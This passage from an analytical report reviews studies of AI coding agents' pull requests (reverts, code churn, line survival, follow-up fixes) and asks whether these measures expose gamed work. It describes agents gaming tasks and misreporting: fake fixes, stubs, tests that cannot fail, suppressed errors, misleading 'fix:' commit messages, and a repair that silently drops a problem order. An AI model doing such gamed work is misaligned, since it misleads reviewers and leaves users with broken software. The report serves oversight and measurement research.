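Kraishan uses the same data to report a churn measure that differs from code churn as defined earlier. It is the number of later commits on the most-changed file per 100 lines changed in the pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for humans. Copilot and Cursor were also below humans, while Codex and Devin were about equal to them. Kraishan concludes that none of the five agents creates more maintenance work per line than humans do.

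Claude Code's result mostly reflects the size of its pull requests. Its median pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52, a ratio of 9.5, which is close to the 10.6-fold difference in churn. Multiplying each group's median churn by its median size suggests roughly two and a half later commits for Claude Code and just under three for humans, though medians don't multiply exactly. In Kraishan's direct comparison of later commits, the difference between Claude Code and humans was negligible. Like code churn, the measure also counts work that repairs nothing, so it is weak evidence of gaming.

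### Reverts inside a pull request

In *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) examined 33,580 agent pull requests with 86,315 commits and found that 2.66% of the pull requests contained at least one reverting commit. The share ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. They describe reverts as a sign that developers judged a change unsuitable after integration, which would make reverts a delayed signal.

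The counting method suggests otherwise, because a commit that belongs to a pull request normally enters the project with it and so can't be a later reaction to the merge. AIDev has a table that lists the commits associated with each pull request (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026), but it holds no later history, so Kraishan had to collect that separately. The number of pull requests is also almost the same as Kraishan's 33,596, of which 9,582 never merged. If the two samples are essentially the same, more than a quarter of the pull requests could not have been reverted after merging.

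Most of the reverting commits were therefore probably corrections made before the merge, such as when a reviewer objected to an agent's change and the agent or a person undid it. Some pull requests may instead revert an older merged change, but their authors didn't necessarily write the faulty code. Without the dates of the original changes, the 2.66% can't be used as a rate of delayed failure.

Kraishan found that Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews, 3.6 on average, and the most requests for changes. More review gives people more chances to undo something, so Copilot's high share of reverting commits could be partly due to reviewers catching more problems before the merge.

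Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits and sorted the reasons for the reverts into eight categories. The largest was unintended side effects and overengineering (22.33%), followed by functional incorrectness (22.13%), code quality (17.71%) and problems with dependencies, the outside packages that a program needs (12.47%). A fake fix would probably fall under functional incorrectness, along with honest mistakes. Overengineering is almost the opposite of gaming, since the agent did more than anyone asked.

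### Why the published rates differ so much

*Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026) reports far lower revert rates, using data from Greptile, a code review company that Gupta co-founded. The data cover 918,263 pull requests merged between 15 March and 14 April 2026. Gupta identified reverts by their GitHub-generated branch names, which link each revert to a specific pull request. Per 1,000 merged pull requests, developers reverted 1.19 from Codex, 1.80 from Claude, 2.72 from humans, 3.41 from Cursor's background agents and 3.50 from Devin. Gupta gives a general figure of 4 per 1,000, but the rates by author work out to about 2.5 overall. Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026) shows the same rates by author.

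Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured reverts of single commits instead of pull requests. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human ones. The figures for the agent Aider were 0.17% and 0.90%. OpenHands, another agent, had a higher revert rate than humans, 1.38% against 1.03%, perhaps because people often use it in new projects where they experiment more.

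| Source | What counts as a revert | Out of | Humans | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | A revert-style commit on the most-changed file within 90 days | Merged pull requests | 11.5% | 6.1% to 14.5% |
| Oukay and colleagues | A reverting commit inside the pull request | Agent pull requests | Not compared | 0.7% to 7.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | A later revert of the commit | Commits | 0.90% to 1.6% | 0.17% to 1.38% |
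| Gupta | A GitHub revert branch that names the pull request | Merged pull requests | 0.27% | 0.12% to 0.35% |

Kraishan's human rate is 42 times Gupta's, and the length of follow-up explains only a little of that difference. Gupta published on 5 May, so the pull requests had between 21 and 51 days in which a revert could appear, compared with 90 days in Kraishan's study. But in all six projects that Shimagaki and colleagues studied, at least half of the eventual reverts happened within 35 days, so a longer window might double Gupta's rates.

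The samples also differ. Kraishan studied public projects in 2025, and Gupta studied customers of a review company in 2026. An automated reviewer had checked all of those customers' pull requests, and better review should lead to fewer reverts. But most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Kraishan's overcounts because it includes reverts of other people's changes, while Gupta's undercounts because it leaves out every revert that a developer made without GitHub's revert function. The true rate for a typical project probably lies between the two.

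The studies agree much more on how agents compare with humans than on the revert rates themselves. Codex's revert rate was 53% of the human rate in Kraishan's data and 44% in Gupta's. Devin's was 26% above the human rate in Kraishan's data and 29% above it in Gupta's. Claude's was about two thirds of the human rate both in Gupta's data and in the commits that Khosravani and Mockus studied. This agreement makes it less likely that unrelated reverts produced Kraishan's ranking by chance, although Devin's figure at Greptile is based on only about 39 reverts and could itself be due to chance.

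The agreement doesn't show that the agents' code itself causes the differences, because all three comparisons could share a bias in who uses which agent and for what. To check whether people give agents the easier work, Gupta looked at developers who had opened at least three pull requests of each kind. Their AI-written pull requests were larger than their human-written ones, with a median of 171 changed lines against 143. Developers reverted AI-written pull requests slightly more often than human-written ones among those that touched a single file (3.36 per 1,000 against 2.99), but less often among the largest (2.57 against 3.57). Size is a crude guide to difficulty, and Gupta suspects that developers keep the riskier changes for themselves. Mistakes in identifying who wrote a pull request could also blur these comparisons.

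### What a revert says about gaming

A revert can expose failures that a reading of the code misses. Devin had the highest revert rate at Greptile, but its code had the fewest critical problems per line, according to the company's automated reviewer. Gupta tentatively suggests that Devin sometimes completes the wrong task. A reviewer looking for coding errors could pass such a change, but the person who requested it would want it reverted. Gamed work that is tidy but doesn't do the job could produce the same pattern, though Gupta's data can't confirm either explanation.

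To find out whether an agent gamed a reverted change, a team has to read the reason for the revert, if anyone wrote one, and then the agent's session log. Reverts are few enough to make this practical. At Greptile's overall rate, a team that merges 2,000 pull requests a year would have about five reverts to read.

The rarity of reverts also means that a change nobody reverted is almost as likely to be gamed as any other merged change. In the earlier invented example, 500 of 10,000 merged changes were gamed, and developers reverted 20 of those and 38 of the rest. A reverted change therefore has a 34% chance of being gamed (20 of 58), compared with 5% for all merged changes. For a change that nobody reverted, the chance is still 4.8% (480 of 9,942). Reverts can still help a team choose which changes to investigate.

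The longer a gamed change stays in the codebase, the less likely it is to be reverted, even once someone notices it. Yan and colleagues note that other commits may come to depend on a change, which makes it harder to remove. If the web shop has built a monthly sales report on top of the faulty export by the time a customer complains, removing the agent's code would break the report too. The maintainer will probably repair the export instead, and the revert count will stay at zero.

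## Does code churn expose gamed changes?

When a developer repairs a faulty change in place instead of reverting it, code churn and code survival may still reflect the edit. But they also reflect many edits to code that had nothing wrong with it, so they can expose gaming only if developers rewrite gamed changes noticeably earlier or later than sound ones.

### Three measures called churn

GitClear defines churn as the share of lines pushed to a repository that are reverted or substantially revised within two weeks. Kraishan measures churn by counting later commits to a pull request's most-changed file. Code survival tracks each merged line until someone changes or deletes it.

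The three can give different results for the same edit. In the table below, the agent's merged pull request added 40 lines to the web shop's export file.

| What happens after the merge | Lines churned within two weeks | Later commits to the file | Survival of the 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 10, a colleague rewrites 30 of the lines | 75% | 1 | 30 lines last 10 days |
| The colleague makes the same edit on day 20 | 0% | 1 | 30 lines last 20 days |
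| On day 10, a colleague edits another function in the file | 0% | 1 | All 40 survive |
| On day 10, the maintainer adds a check for missing addresses in front of the lines | 0% | 1 | All 40 survive |

The added check repairs a gamed change, but the repair shows up only in the number of commits. The unrelated edit affects that number in the same way, so the count can't distinguish the two.

The measures also start at different times. Survival studies start counting at the merge, while GitClear's two-week window starts when a developer pushes the line, which may be before anyone has reviewed it. If a developer pushes an agent's draft and rewrites it before opening a pull request, the rewriting counts as churn even though nobody accepted the faulty version.

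### GitClear's research

*Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) measured churn in 153 million changed lines from commercial and open-source repositories. Churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. Harding and Kloster projected 7.1% for 2024 by having an OpenAI model fit a curve to the earlier years.

GitClear's report "Coding on Copilot" had no data on which lines AI had helped to write, so it compared churn with assumed levels of Copilot use (none in 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023) and found a correlation of 0.98. With so few years to compare, almost anything else that grew over the period would correlate about as well. Developers were also mostly revising recent code before AI assistants spread. In GitClear's data, 65.9% of the code that developers updated or deleted in 2020 was less than two weeks old, compared with 71.3% in 2023.

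*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) draws on direct records of AI use from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The data cover 2,172 developer-weeks in commercial teams between September and December 2025.

| Per week | Non-users | Regular AI users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Durable code change (GitClear's own score) | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
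| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |

Regular AI users churned 9.4 times as many lines as non-users but produced only 4.2 times as much output, averaged over several measures. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* summarizes this as 4 to 10 times more durable code and 9 times more churn. Power users churned about 19 times as many lines as non-users and produced about 14 times as much durable code. Their ratio of churn to durable code was therefore only a little over a third higher than that of non-users, while the ratio for regular users was more than double. If AI-written code always needed more rewriting, the heaviest users should have the highest ratio, but this evidence is limited because the group of power users was small.

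Harding attributes most of the gap in output to who uses AI and when. Senior engineers and startups adopted AI early, and the median startup developer produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. Developers also use AI more in weeks when they are already busy writing code. Regular users produced only about 25% more than they themselves had a year earlier. The ninefold churn figure also compares groups, so the same confounders may inflate it, since a senior developer building a prototype at a startup throws away a lot of code with or without AI.

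This research comes from GitClear, a company that Harding runs and that sells this kind of measurement, though reviewers from Google commented on drafts. In 2024, GitClear described churn as best understood as changes that were "incomplete or erroneous" when the author pushed them. By 2026, Harding stressed that churn has many causes, including changes of mind about the product, and listed its relation to defect rates as a question for future research. Harding also suggests that senior developers use "heavy churn" to polish AI output before it reaches review. If so, much of the extra churn comes from correcting code before it is accepted, and gamed work that enters the codebase is work that those corrections missed.

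GitClear's 2026 study found that error-hiding code had become more common, but Harding told LeadDev that churn rose "only somewhat". Harding added that AI "strongly prefers to write code that won't be labeled as a defect". If that is right, hidden faults could build up with little effect on churn, though trends across all code can't test the idea.

### How survival analysis works

A two-week limit treats a line rewritten on day 15 the same as one that lasts ten years. Survival analysis avoids this by using the time until each line changes. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied this method to public projects in the AIDev dataset.

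The study measured a line's survival from when its pull request merged into the project's main branch until a later commit on that branch changed or deleted the line, for any reason. The study identified that commit by using a Git command to find the last version in which the line still existed, then taking the next commit that touched the file.

Many lines were still untouched when the study ended on 31 December 2025. Statisticians call such lines censored, because their full lifespan is unknown. AIDev's pull requests run to 1 August 2025, so every line had at least five months of follow-up.

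An invented example shows how the method uses censored lines. Pull request A adds 60 lines with 200 days left in the study, and pull request B adds 40 lines with 150 days left.

- Ten days after each merge, developers change ten lines of each pull request. Of the 100 lines, 80% remain.
- On day 150, the study ends for B. Its 30 untouched lines drop out of the count, which leaves A's 50.
- On day 180, a developer changes ten of those 50 lines, so 80% of them remain.

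The estimated chance that a line lasts beyond day 180 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Counting B's 30 lines as survivors would give 70%, which is too high because nobody observed them after day 150.

To compare agents with humans, Rahman and colleagues used a Cox model, which estimates the hazard ratio. Leaving out some detail, it assumes that:

rate of modification = the project's usual rate for code of that age × the hazard ratio (for agent-written lines only) × an adjustment for the pull request's size

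Each project has its own usual rate, so this comparison is made within each repository. A hazard ratio below 1 means developers modify agent lines later or less often.

The researchers also had to decide how much each line should count. They give the example of a repository with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody modifies. Developers modified 91% of the human code (10,000 of 10,990 lines) if every line counts equally, but only 1% if every pull request does.

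Rahman and colleagues weighted each pull request equally in their main analysis because they wanted to describe typical contributions. Equal weighting also works for measuring how many changes are gamed, since a fake fix is one gamed change whether it has 12 lines or 12,000. Counting lines would be better for estimating how much of a codebase needs repair.

### How long agent-written lines last

The main analysis followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. It grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as supervised assistants, which work on tasks a developer starts and reviews, and treated Devin separately as a more autonomous agent.

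| Author | Pull requests | Lines modified by the end of 2025 | Hazard ratio against humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1,327 | 34.5% | 1 (baseline) |
| All agents | 1,467 | 28.0% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |
| Supervised assistants | 1,055 | 24.1% | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) |
| Devin | 412 | 38.0% | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

Developers modified a larger share of Devin's lines than of human lines overall, but Devin's hazard ratio, which only compares code within the same repository, is slightly below 1.

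Agent code had no early disadvantage. In the first 14 days, the hazard ratio for all agents was 1.01, and developers modified 8.3% of the supervised assistants' lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of human lines. Agents gained an advantage later, when the hazard ratio fell to 0.85 from day 14 to day 90 and to 0.65 after that. Over the first 90 days, agent lines stayed untouched only 0.8 days longer on average, a difference that chance could explain.

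These results contradict the idea that agent code is merged quickly and soon rewritten, but they are weaker evidence that it lasts longer than human code. When every line counted equally, the hazard ratio for all agents was 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20. Timing may also matter, because the supervised assistants' median pull request merged about ten weeks later than the median human one. Among code from the same repository and month, the supervised assistants' hazard ratio was 0.96, though few months had enough data for a precise estimate.

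### How the choice of method changes the result

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, published by the same researchers in November 2026, tests how far such findings depend on nine choices: how to track a line, which files to include, what unit to count, what qualifies as a modification, how to classify each modification's purpose, whether to compare code within or across repositories, how to calculate uncertainty, how long to follow the code, and how to identify who modified it.

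Some common methods miscount churn. If a tool follows a line by its number in the file, inserting one line at the top makes every line below appear to change. In a manual check of about 300 lines, only 35.9% of the modifications reported by such a tracker were real, compared with 98.7% for a tracker that followed the line itself. Generated files cause a similar problem because a project rewrites them whole. Including these files, along with copied third-party code, raised the share of modified human lines from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because of one bundled file.

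A modification can also be trivial. Of the edits that changed a line's text, 18.8% affected only whitespace. In lingo.dev, one commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin so that an automated check would pass. An ordinary churn count includes all 128 lines, although only 17 of the changes altered the structure of the code.

The researchers plotted a specification curve, which shows the hazard ratio under every workable combination of the choices that affect survival. There were 88 combinations, 44 for the supervised assistants and 44 for Devin. For the supervised assistants, developers modified agent lines significantly later than human lines in 24 combinations and significantly sooner in one, and the other 19 showed no significant difference. The hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44, meaning that developers tended to modify agent lines later.

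To test whether chance could produce this many significant results, the researchers shuffled the agent and human labels among pull requests 500 times and repeated the analysis. In comparisons within repositories and in those across them, fewer than one shuffle in 100 produced as many "later" results for the supervised assistants. The lower hazard ratio from the original study also remained, at 0.77, when each pull request counted once within its repository. Copilot accounts for much of the effect. In separate analyses of each agent that counted every line equally, only Copilot's interval excluded 1.

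Whether developers modify Devin's code significantly sooner than human code depends on how researchers calculate uncertainty. One formatting commit can change 5,000 lines at once, which is closer to one event than to 5,000, so treating each line as independent makes the interval far too narrow. Grouping lines by repository accounts for the commits and habits that affect all of a project's code. In comparisons across repositories, developers modified Devin's code significantly sooner in 15 of 22 combinations when researchers treated lines as independent, but in only three when they grouped lines by repository. Shuffling the labels often produced as many significant results. In comparisons within repositories, none of the 22 combinations showed a significant difference after grouping.

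The estimate itself moves too. All the rows below use the same tracker and exclude generated files.

| How the comparison works | Devin's hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Each line counts once, lines treated as independent | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.91) |
| Each line counts once, lines grouped by repository | 0.90 (0.43 to 1.89) |
| The same, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 (0.87 to 2.34) |
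| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 (0.91 to 1.55) |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 1.56 (1.07 to 2.28) |
| Each line counts once, only within repositories | 1.06 (0.41 to 2.08) |

Devin's largest pull request added 36,537 lines to the project pdfme, 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and developers had modified only 4.8% of those 36,537 lines. Without this pull request, the estimated modification rate for Devin's code rises from slightly below the human rate to about 40% above it, although neither estimate differs significantly from the human rate. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin and human code. Within them, the study could reliably detect a difference only if developers modified Devin's code at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

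*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* turns these findings into a ten-point checklist for researchers. Each of four points could change the estimate for Devin or its statistical significance on its own: which files and weights to use, whether to compare within repositories, how to group lines when calculating uncertainty, and how long to follow the code. The checklist also includes publishing results under many combinations of choices instead of one.

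A team measuring its own churn should take similar precautions by excluding generated files, showing results both per line and per pull request, and comparing agents only with humans on the same project. Even then, a single project can give an extreme result. In the project weave, developers modified 17.2% of the supervised assistants' lines and 93.2% of the human-written lines. In mini-qr, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%, but the assistants' figure was based on only 30 lines.

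### Why gamed changes can have high or low churn

A gamed change will have high churn if someone finds the problem quickly and rewrites the code. Some of Devin's edits to its own merged code might be examples of this. Half of those edits came within 2.8 days of the merge, and when the researchers read 20 of them, they found that 14 continued the original work. Seven of the 14 continued the same feature or fix, and the other seven were the next item in a series of similar tasks. In the first seven, a user may have noticed that the agent had left the job unfinished and sent it back, or may have planned to do the job in stages.

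Other gamed changes will have low churn, including unused code and tests that cannot fail. In the first study by Rahman and colleagues, lines in test files lasted longer than other lines, with a hazard ratio of 0.73. Test files also held 35.6% of the supervised assistants' lines, against 24.1% of human lines. Useless tests in those files would make the agents' average survival look better. Survival data also can't show whether developers left Devin's 36,537 lines in pdfme alone because the code works or because few people use it.

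Skipped work can also leave churn unchanged. If the agent handles missing addresses in the spreadsheet export but skips the PDF export it also promised, the repair may only add new lines, without changing the ones the agent wrote.

Developers often edit good code to extend it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* estimates that only about one in four of the commits that modified agent or human code fixed a defect. Churn also seems to depend heavily on which file the code is in. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which agent-written files developers would change again. A simple model using only a file's size and recent changes scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that used the words in the code scored about 0.70.

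As with reverts, an average across all agent code can hide gaming. If 5% of agent changes were gamed and developers modified those twice as fast as the rest, they would modify agent code only about 5% faster overall. The interval around the original hazard ratio of 0.83 extends about 10% in each direction, so the study could easily miss an effect of that size.

### What result would make churn informative

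A useful test would start with changes that researchers already know were gamed, for instance from session logs. They would match each one with a sound change of similar size by the same agent in the same project, merged in the same month and in a file with a similar recent history. They would then compare how long the changes lasted, counting each change once and reporting each kind of gaming separately. Combining hidden errors with obvious stubs could cancel out their effects if the errors are rewritten slowly and the stubs quickly.

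Researchers would also need to choose the follow-up period before looking at the results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reports that Devin's code appeared to change 1.7 times as fast as human code in the first week after merging, but its researchers had picked that week after seeing the curves. When they chose an early period using half of the repositories and tested it on the other half, the effect did not appear in any of five attempts.

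Such a study might need only about 200 sound changes and 200 gamed ones. A standard calculation gives that sample size for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if developers rewrite 10% of sound changes and 20% of gamed ones within two weeks. The 10% figure is roughly in line with the shares of lines above. The study would need more changes if many came from the same projects.

Even that result would be of limited use for finding gamed work. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 merged changes were gamed. Developers would rewrite 100 of those within two weeks, along with 950 of the 9,500 others, so a rewritten change would have a 9.5% chance of being gamed. A team would have to read all 1,050 rewritten changes to find the 100 gamed ones. By checking reverts, the team found only 20 gamed changes but had to read just 58 changes. If developers rewrote every gamed change within two weeks,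 the chance that a rewritten change was gamed would rise to only 34% (500 of 1,450), the same as for a reverted change.

Churn might expose gamed changes better if a team ignored formatting and planned extensions, and counted only cases where someone replaced most of a change in a file that otherwise rarely changes. If that happened to 1% of 9,500 sound changes and 10% of 500 gamed ones, the team would have 145 changes to read, 50 of them gamed.

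If gamed changes instead lasted longer than matched sound ones, that result would be harder to use. Developers had left 72% of agent-written lines untouched by the end of the first study, so searching long-lived lines for gaming would mean searching most of the code.

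## Do follow-up fixes and reopened bugs expose gamed changes?

A team that counts only repairs, instead of all rewrites, should have fewer sound changes to sort through. In the churn example, 100 of the 1,050 rewritten changes were gamed. Suppose all 100 of those rewrites were repairs, but only a quarter of the other 950 were. A quarter is roughly the share of modifying commits that fixed a defect in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. A team that could recognise repairs would then read 338 changes instead of 1,050 and still find all 100 gamed ones, which would make up 30% of the changes it read.

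The rest would be repairs of honest bugs. Someone also has to decide which later edits are repairs, which turns out to be difficult.

### How a study recognises a repair

Two large studies have compared repairs to code written by agents and by humans, one by tracking lines of code and the other by pairing pull requests.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed each merged line of code until a later commit changed or deleted it, then classified the purpose of that commit. Their program applies rules based on the types of file the commit changed, prefixes such as "fix:" in its message, and keywords. If the rules give no clear answer, a language model classifies the commit from its message and file names. Bug fixes, security fixes and reverts count as corrective maintenance.

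The label applies to the whole commit, so if the web shop's maintainer fixes a tax calculation and tidies the export code in the same commit, the export lines also count as repaired. As with churn, a repair that only adds new lines doesn't count.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) searched for candidate fixes to merged pull requests in the AIDev dataset. A candidate had to merge in the same repository within 30 days, carry AIDev's "fix" label and edit at least one of the same files. Files that nearly every pull request touches, such as changelogs, didn't count.

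Two of the researchers then read 50 candidate pairs and judged whether the later pull request repaired the specific change the earlier one introduced. They agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, classified the other 4,716 pairs using the same question. In a later check of 60 pairs the model labelled as direct fixes, a researcher agreed with 54 of the labels.

Of 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later fix to the same file, but only 4.5% had a verified one. A team that counted every candidate would therefore be wrong roughly four times out of five. Verification still misses some repairs, such as those developers make as part of a new feature.

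### Bug fixes to agent-written lines

Xia and Miller studied 182 public repositories with sustained agent use, from May 2025 to May 2026. They compared agent-written and human-written lines within each repository.

| Why a later commit changed or deleted the line | Hazard ratio, agents against humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Any reason | 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) |
| Any corrective reason | 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) |
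| Bug fix | 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16) |
| Security fix | 1.20 (0.82 to 1.75) |
| Revert | 1.42 (0.57 to 3.54) |

Overall churn doesn't differ clearly between agent and human code, but bug-fixing commits changed more of the agent code. Within 180 days of the merge, they had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The estimated revert rate is also higher for agent lines, but the estimate is too imprecise to use. It is consistent with anything from about 40% fewer reverts than for human lines to three and a half times as many.

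Most of the gap in corrective maintenance opened in the first few weeks, and after that the two curves ran roughly parallel. We would expect this pattern from faults that show up in ordinary use. Suppressed errors and stubs that rarely run would tend to widen the gap later, when someone ran into them. Either agents left few such faults in these projects or nobody had found them yet.

Fixes also became more common as projects accumulated agent-written code. When the agent-written share of a repository's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a fix were about 8% higher. The increase was about the same for commits by human developers alone, so they were doing some of the extra work.

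Xia and Miller also looked for project habits associated with faster modification of agent code, and merging without review was the clearest. For each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged unreviewed, the hazard ratio for agent lines was about 6% higher. The estimate covers all edits, not just repairs, and its interval barely excludes no effect. The model's six project characteristics together explained 6% of the variation between projects. Skipping review removes a chance to catch a gamed change, but the association is too weak and too general to show that gamed changes were merged as a result.

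### Why the result depends on the classifier

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applied the same design to AIDev data and got different results depending on how repairs were labelled. With labels mainly from keyword rules, the hazard ratio for corrective edits was 0.68, so agent code seemed to need fewer repairs than human code. The ratio rose to 1.37 with labels from language models, which would mean agent code needed more. Neither estimate differed significantly from 1.

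Keyword rules classify a commit by the words in its message, and developers use the word "fix" loosely. For example, the lingo.dev commit that restyled Devin's code was titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". The rules labelled it a repair, while two of three language models labelled it an improvement to working code. Among 5,303 commits, the rules labelled 584 as repairs when all three models labelled them as something else. All three models labelled 57 as repairs when the rules did not.

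If such errors affected agent and human code equally, they would mostly hide a real difference. But when commits are worded differently in the two groups, the errors can create a false difference or reverse a real one. In an early version of the researchers' rules, for example, the keyword "auth", meant to catch security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to their commits. That made the share of preventive maintenance look much higher for agent code (29.7%) than for human code (18.8%).

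The language models' labels deserve more weight than the keyword rules'. On 618 hand-labelled commits, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.71 for agreement with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the keyword rules scored 0.38. Two people who labelled the same commits scored 0.68 with each other, so the models did about as well as a second person would. The models' estimate of 1.37 is also fairly close to the 1.49 Xia and Miller found. Xia and Miller's program scored 0.94 against one author's labels for 100 commits, which suggests its rules are much better than simple keywords, though the sample is small.

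Relying on commit messages is a particular problem for detecting gamed work. Agents write many of these messages themselves, and the language models relied on them almost entirely. The models' agreement with people was no better when they could also see the code change. If an agent commits a fake fix under the title "fix: handle missing addresses", a classifier will probably record a repair. The old code then appears to have had a bug that is now fixed, and the fake fix looks like sound new code until somebody repairs it.

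### Follow-up fixes within 30 days

Pairing pull requests avoids some of these problems because the judge sees both changes and must connect them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ended follow-up for both groups on 28 June 2025 to make the comparison between agents and humans fair. Within 30 days of merging, 3.68% of 2,012 agent pull requests had a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. In repositories that had both, the odds ratio was 1.62 (interval 1.10 to 2.39). It was 1.41 for unverified candidates, so requiring verification gave a somewhat larger gap, although the two intervals overlap.

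In both groups, half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week. As with the bug-fixed lines, the count mainly reflects faults that people notice quickly.

Follow-up fixes rank the agents differently than reverts do. Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes, 5.5%, but Kraishan's study of reverts found that developers reverted its changes at about half the human rate. Codex's users may prefer to fix a faulty change rather than revert it. The figures for individual agents come from different projects, so they may also reflect who uses each agent. Either way, a team that tracked only reverts could overrate Codex.

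As with reverts, we can't infer the amount of gaming from the extra repairs. Suppose that developers repaired 2.34% of agents' ungamed changes within 30 days, the same rate as for human changes, and a fifth of gamed ones. About 8% of agent changes would then have to be gamed to produce the observed repair rate of 3.68%. If developers repaired every gamed change within 30 days, the share would be 1.4%. If agents make more honest mistakes than people, it could be zero.

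Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also checked whether anything visible at the time of merging predicted a later fix. Among agent pull requests in the same repository that changed a similar number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Having ten times as many review comments and other review items was associated with 2.4 times the odds. Both counts are probably higher for difficult tasks. They would be poor warnings of gaming, because an agent that takes a shortcut may finish in a single commit and give a reviewer little to object to.

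### Who repairs agent-written code

Published studies seem to disagree about who does the later work on agents' code, largely because they count different things. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that humans do most of the later work on files that agents created. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent made 69.6% of verified fixes to an agent's changes, humans made 27.4% and another agent made 3.0%.

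| Source | Later work on agent code that the study counts | Share done by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | All later commits to files that agents created, over at least six months | 16.8% |
| *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* | Commits that modified agent-written lines, over at least five months | 12.3% |
| The same | Follow-up pull requests that modified those lines within 30 days | 25.5% for Devin's code, 13.3% for the supervised assistants' |
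| Xia and Miller | Agent-written lines that bug-fixing commits changed | Close to half |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes within 30 days | 72.6% |

People do most of the general maintenance, such as extending features and reorganising code, while agents do a larger share of the early repairs. When an agent modifies agent-written code, it is nearly always the same agent that wrote the code. For example, Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that modified Devin's lines.

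The 69.6% figure may be too high, however, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes only among the agent and human pull requests in their dataset. The human pull requests are a selection and end on 28 June 2025, while the agent ones continue until 30 July, so the study could not find human fixes from July. GitHub Copilot had the highest rate of self-repair, 95% of 40 fixes, but the human data did not cover the full 30 days after any of the repaired changes merged.

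Sawada and colleagues, by contrast, found that files created by agents received fewer bug fixes than files created by humans. They compared 508 files of each kind from the same 100 repositories. The agents' files received 181 bug-fixing commits, or 11.7% of all their later commits, while the humans' files received 284, or 16.8%. They left out Codex, which had the highest rate of follow-up fixes in the other study, because its commits don't carry its name. They also looked only at new files, so they missed faults that agents introduced when editing existing code.

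Code that gets little maintenance isn't necessarily high quality, because developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and some files may not be in use.

### When an agent repairs its own work

If an agent's follow-up fix works, the record shows that the first change failed, but not who noticed the failure. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that agents other than Codex wrote an average of 87.4% of the commits in the fixes they opened. Even so, a person may have found the fault, which is the step that exposes gaming, and then described it to the agent and told it to try again.

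The follow-up fix can be gamed too. In the web shop, a customer complains that the export file is empty, and the maintainer passes the complaint to the agent. The agent leaves out the order with the missing address rather than handling that case, so the file now contains all the other orders and looks right. A judge who reads the two changes could easily accept the second as a direct fix for the first. The studies did not run the repaired code to check whether the fault was gone.

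An agent also has to build on its own earlier work. Pan and Zhang (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured how this affects its success, using 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. The agent did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Starting from its own work lowered the success rate on hidden tests in all ten combinations of agent system and model, by 5.6 percentage points on average. These were new tasks, not repairs, and some of the loss could come from tests that the inherited code already failed. Still, the result suggests that an agent's earlier work is a slightly worse base for its next attempt than a person's.

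Completion telemetry counts the faulty export as one merged change and the repair as another, so the agent earns two successes for one job, or for none if the repair is fake. At the rates above, 45 of every 1,000 merged agent changes would need a verified fix within a month, and the same agent would supply about 31 of those fixes. The inflation is small on average, but it rewards faulty work, because an agent that did the job properly the first time would earn only one success. A team can avoid this by linking each fix to the change it repairs and counting the pair as one task.

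Repeated fixes to the same change might be a better warning of gaming than a single fix. The 203 agent changes that needed a fix had 263 verified fixes, about 1.3 each, while the 95 human changes that needed one had 110, about 1.2 each. A second fix can mean that the first didn't work or that the change had two separate faults.

### Why people reopen bugs

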